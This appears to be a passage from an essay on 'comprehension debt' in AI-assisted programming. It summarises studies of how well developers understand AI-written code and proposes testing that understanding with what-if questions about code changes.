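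These experiments each lasted a few hours at most. Ahmad's study draws on 621 diary entries by 207 students, who worked in teams for eight weeks and could use AI however they liked. Some of them accepted code that worked and found out only when they needed to change it that they didn't understand it. One student then struggled with even the simplest syntax of the programming language. Others relied on the AI for the knowledge they needed to check its answers, so they couldn't tell when it was wrong. But one student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. The diaries show how comprehension debt can build up and cause problems later. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, since the students chose what to write about.

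### Which kinds of understanding did the experiments test?

All these researchers set out to measure understanding, but they tested at least five different abilities. The table leaves out the quizzes that combined several abilities in one score.

| Ability | How researchers tested it | Did people with more AI help do worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling code | Recognising snippets from one's own program | Yes, by a wide margin |
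| Explaining code | Saying what a snippet is for | Yes |
| Spotting a harmful change | Finding planted mutations | Yes, somewhat |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Saying what would happen if a snippet changed or disappeared | No clear difference |
| Making a change | Adding a feature without the AI tool used earlier | No clear difference |

Predicting the effect of a change is the only task that directly tests knowledge of counterfactual dependence. Making a change tests it less directly, because people can also succeed through trial and error or by starting from good code. Spotting a mutation requires this knowledge only when people don't remember the original and have to work out what the altered line would do. Recall alone is closer to Mira's memorised table of answers about the heated room, although someone who remembers which functions a program contains can more easily guess where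 a change might have effects.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that AI damages people's memory of their code but not their ability to predict what a change will do. The tests of prediction used a handful of questions and small groups of students, and Balepur and colleagues asked about snippets that the students could see. In real systems, dangerous mistakes often involve parts that nobody is looking at. Before Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from their servers, they needed to know what an order's flag would do without it, and they could not have learned that from the code they were removing.

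Nobody in these experiments worked on a large system built mainly by agents. The coding agent in Balepur and colleagues' study helped produce JavaScript files of about 125 lines, and the shopping site, though larger, was based on a ready-made template. When agents have written 100,000 lines, perhaps no developer remembers the original, and many what-if questions will concern interactions between distant parts. The experiments also didn't test whether people notice side effects they aren't asked about, or how well they predict the effects of a change weeks after finishing the code.

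The AI tools were also weaker than today's. Several of the studies used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a small open model. A better model might write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand. But it would also make fewer mistakes for them to fix, and five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said their own mistakes while programming had later helped them find mutations.

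### Scoring answers to what-if questions

González Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt proposed a more systematic test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as an ability that people or AI systems show by performing tasks. The tasks in their benchmark would be to provide information, give explanations, and infer how things would differ in other circumstances.

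They had science in mind, but the same kinds of question work for code. For the shop that takes 10% off orders of more than 10 kg, an examiner might ask:

- What does a 20 kg order cost?
- Why does an 11 kg order cost less than a 10 kg one?
- What would a 10.5 kg order cost if someone replaced "more than 10" with "at least 11"?

Someone could answer the question about the 20 kg order from an old receipt, but answering the one about the 10.5 kg order requires working out how the price depends on the rule.

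Understanding of code is easier to test than understanding of most science, because examiners don't need an expert to tell them the right answer. They can change a copy of the program, run it and see what happens. They can also produce questions in bulk. Balepur and colleagues wrote question templates and had an AI model fill them in with pieces of each student's program. Balepur's and Qiao's groups both asked the most demanding kind of question in the benchmark that González Barman and colleagues proposed, though neither group set out to build that benchmark.

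Such a score is useful only if the questions are well chosen. Examiners could ask about changes the team is likely to make, and include some that have no effect so that developers can't score well by always predicting a problem. They could also put the questions to developers who have never seen the code, much as Oertel and colleagues included an unseen program. If these newcomers do as well as the team, the questions test general programming knowledge rather than understanding of this system.

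Multiple-choice options also tell people which outcomes to think about. To find out whether a developer would foresee a side effect, an examiner has to ask for everything that would change, without giving hints. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, recommends giving students a change request some time after they finish a piece of work, to see whether their understanding has lasted.

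Examiners must also decide whether developers may use AI during the test. Allowing it is closer to how developers work, but the score then measures what the developer and the tool can do together. Testing without AI shows what the developer could do during an outage, or when the AI's prediction looks wrong. A team that scores well only with AI depends on the AI's predictions being right.
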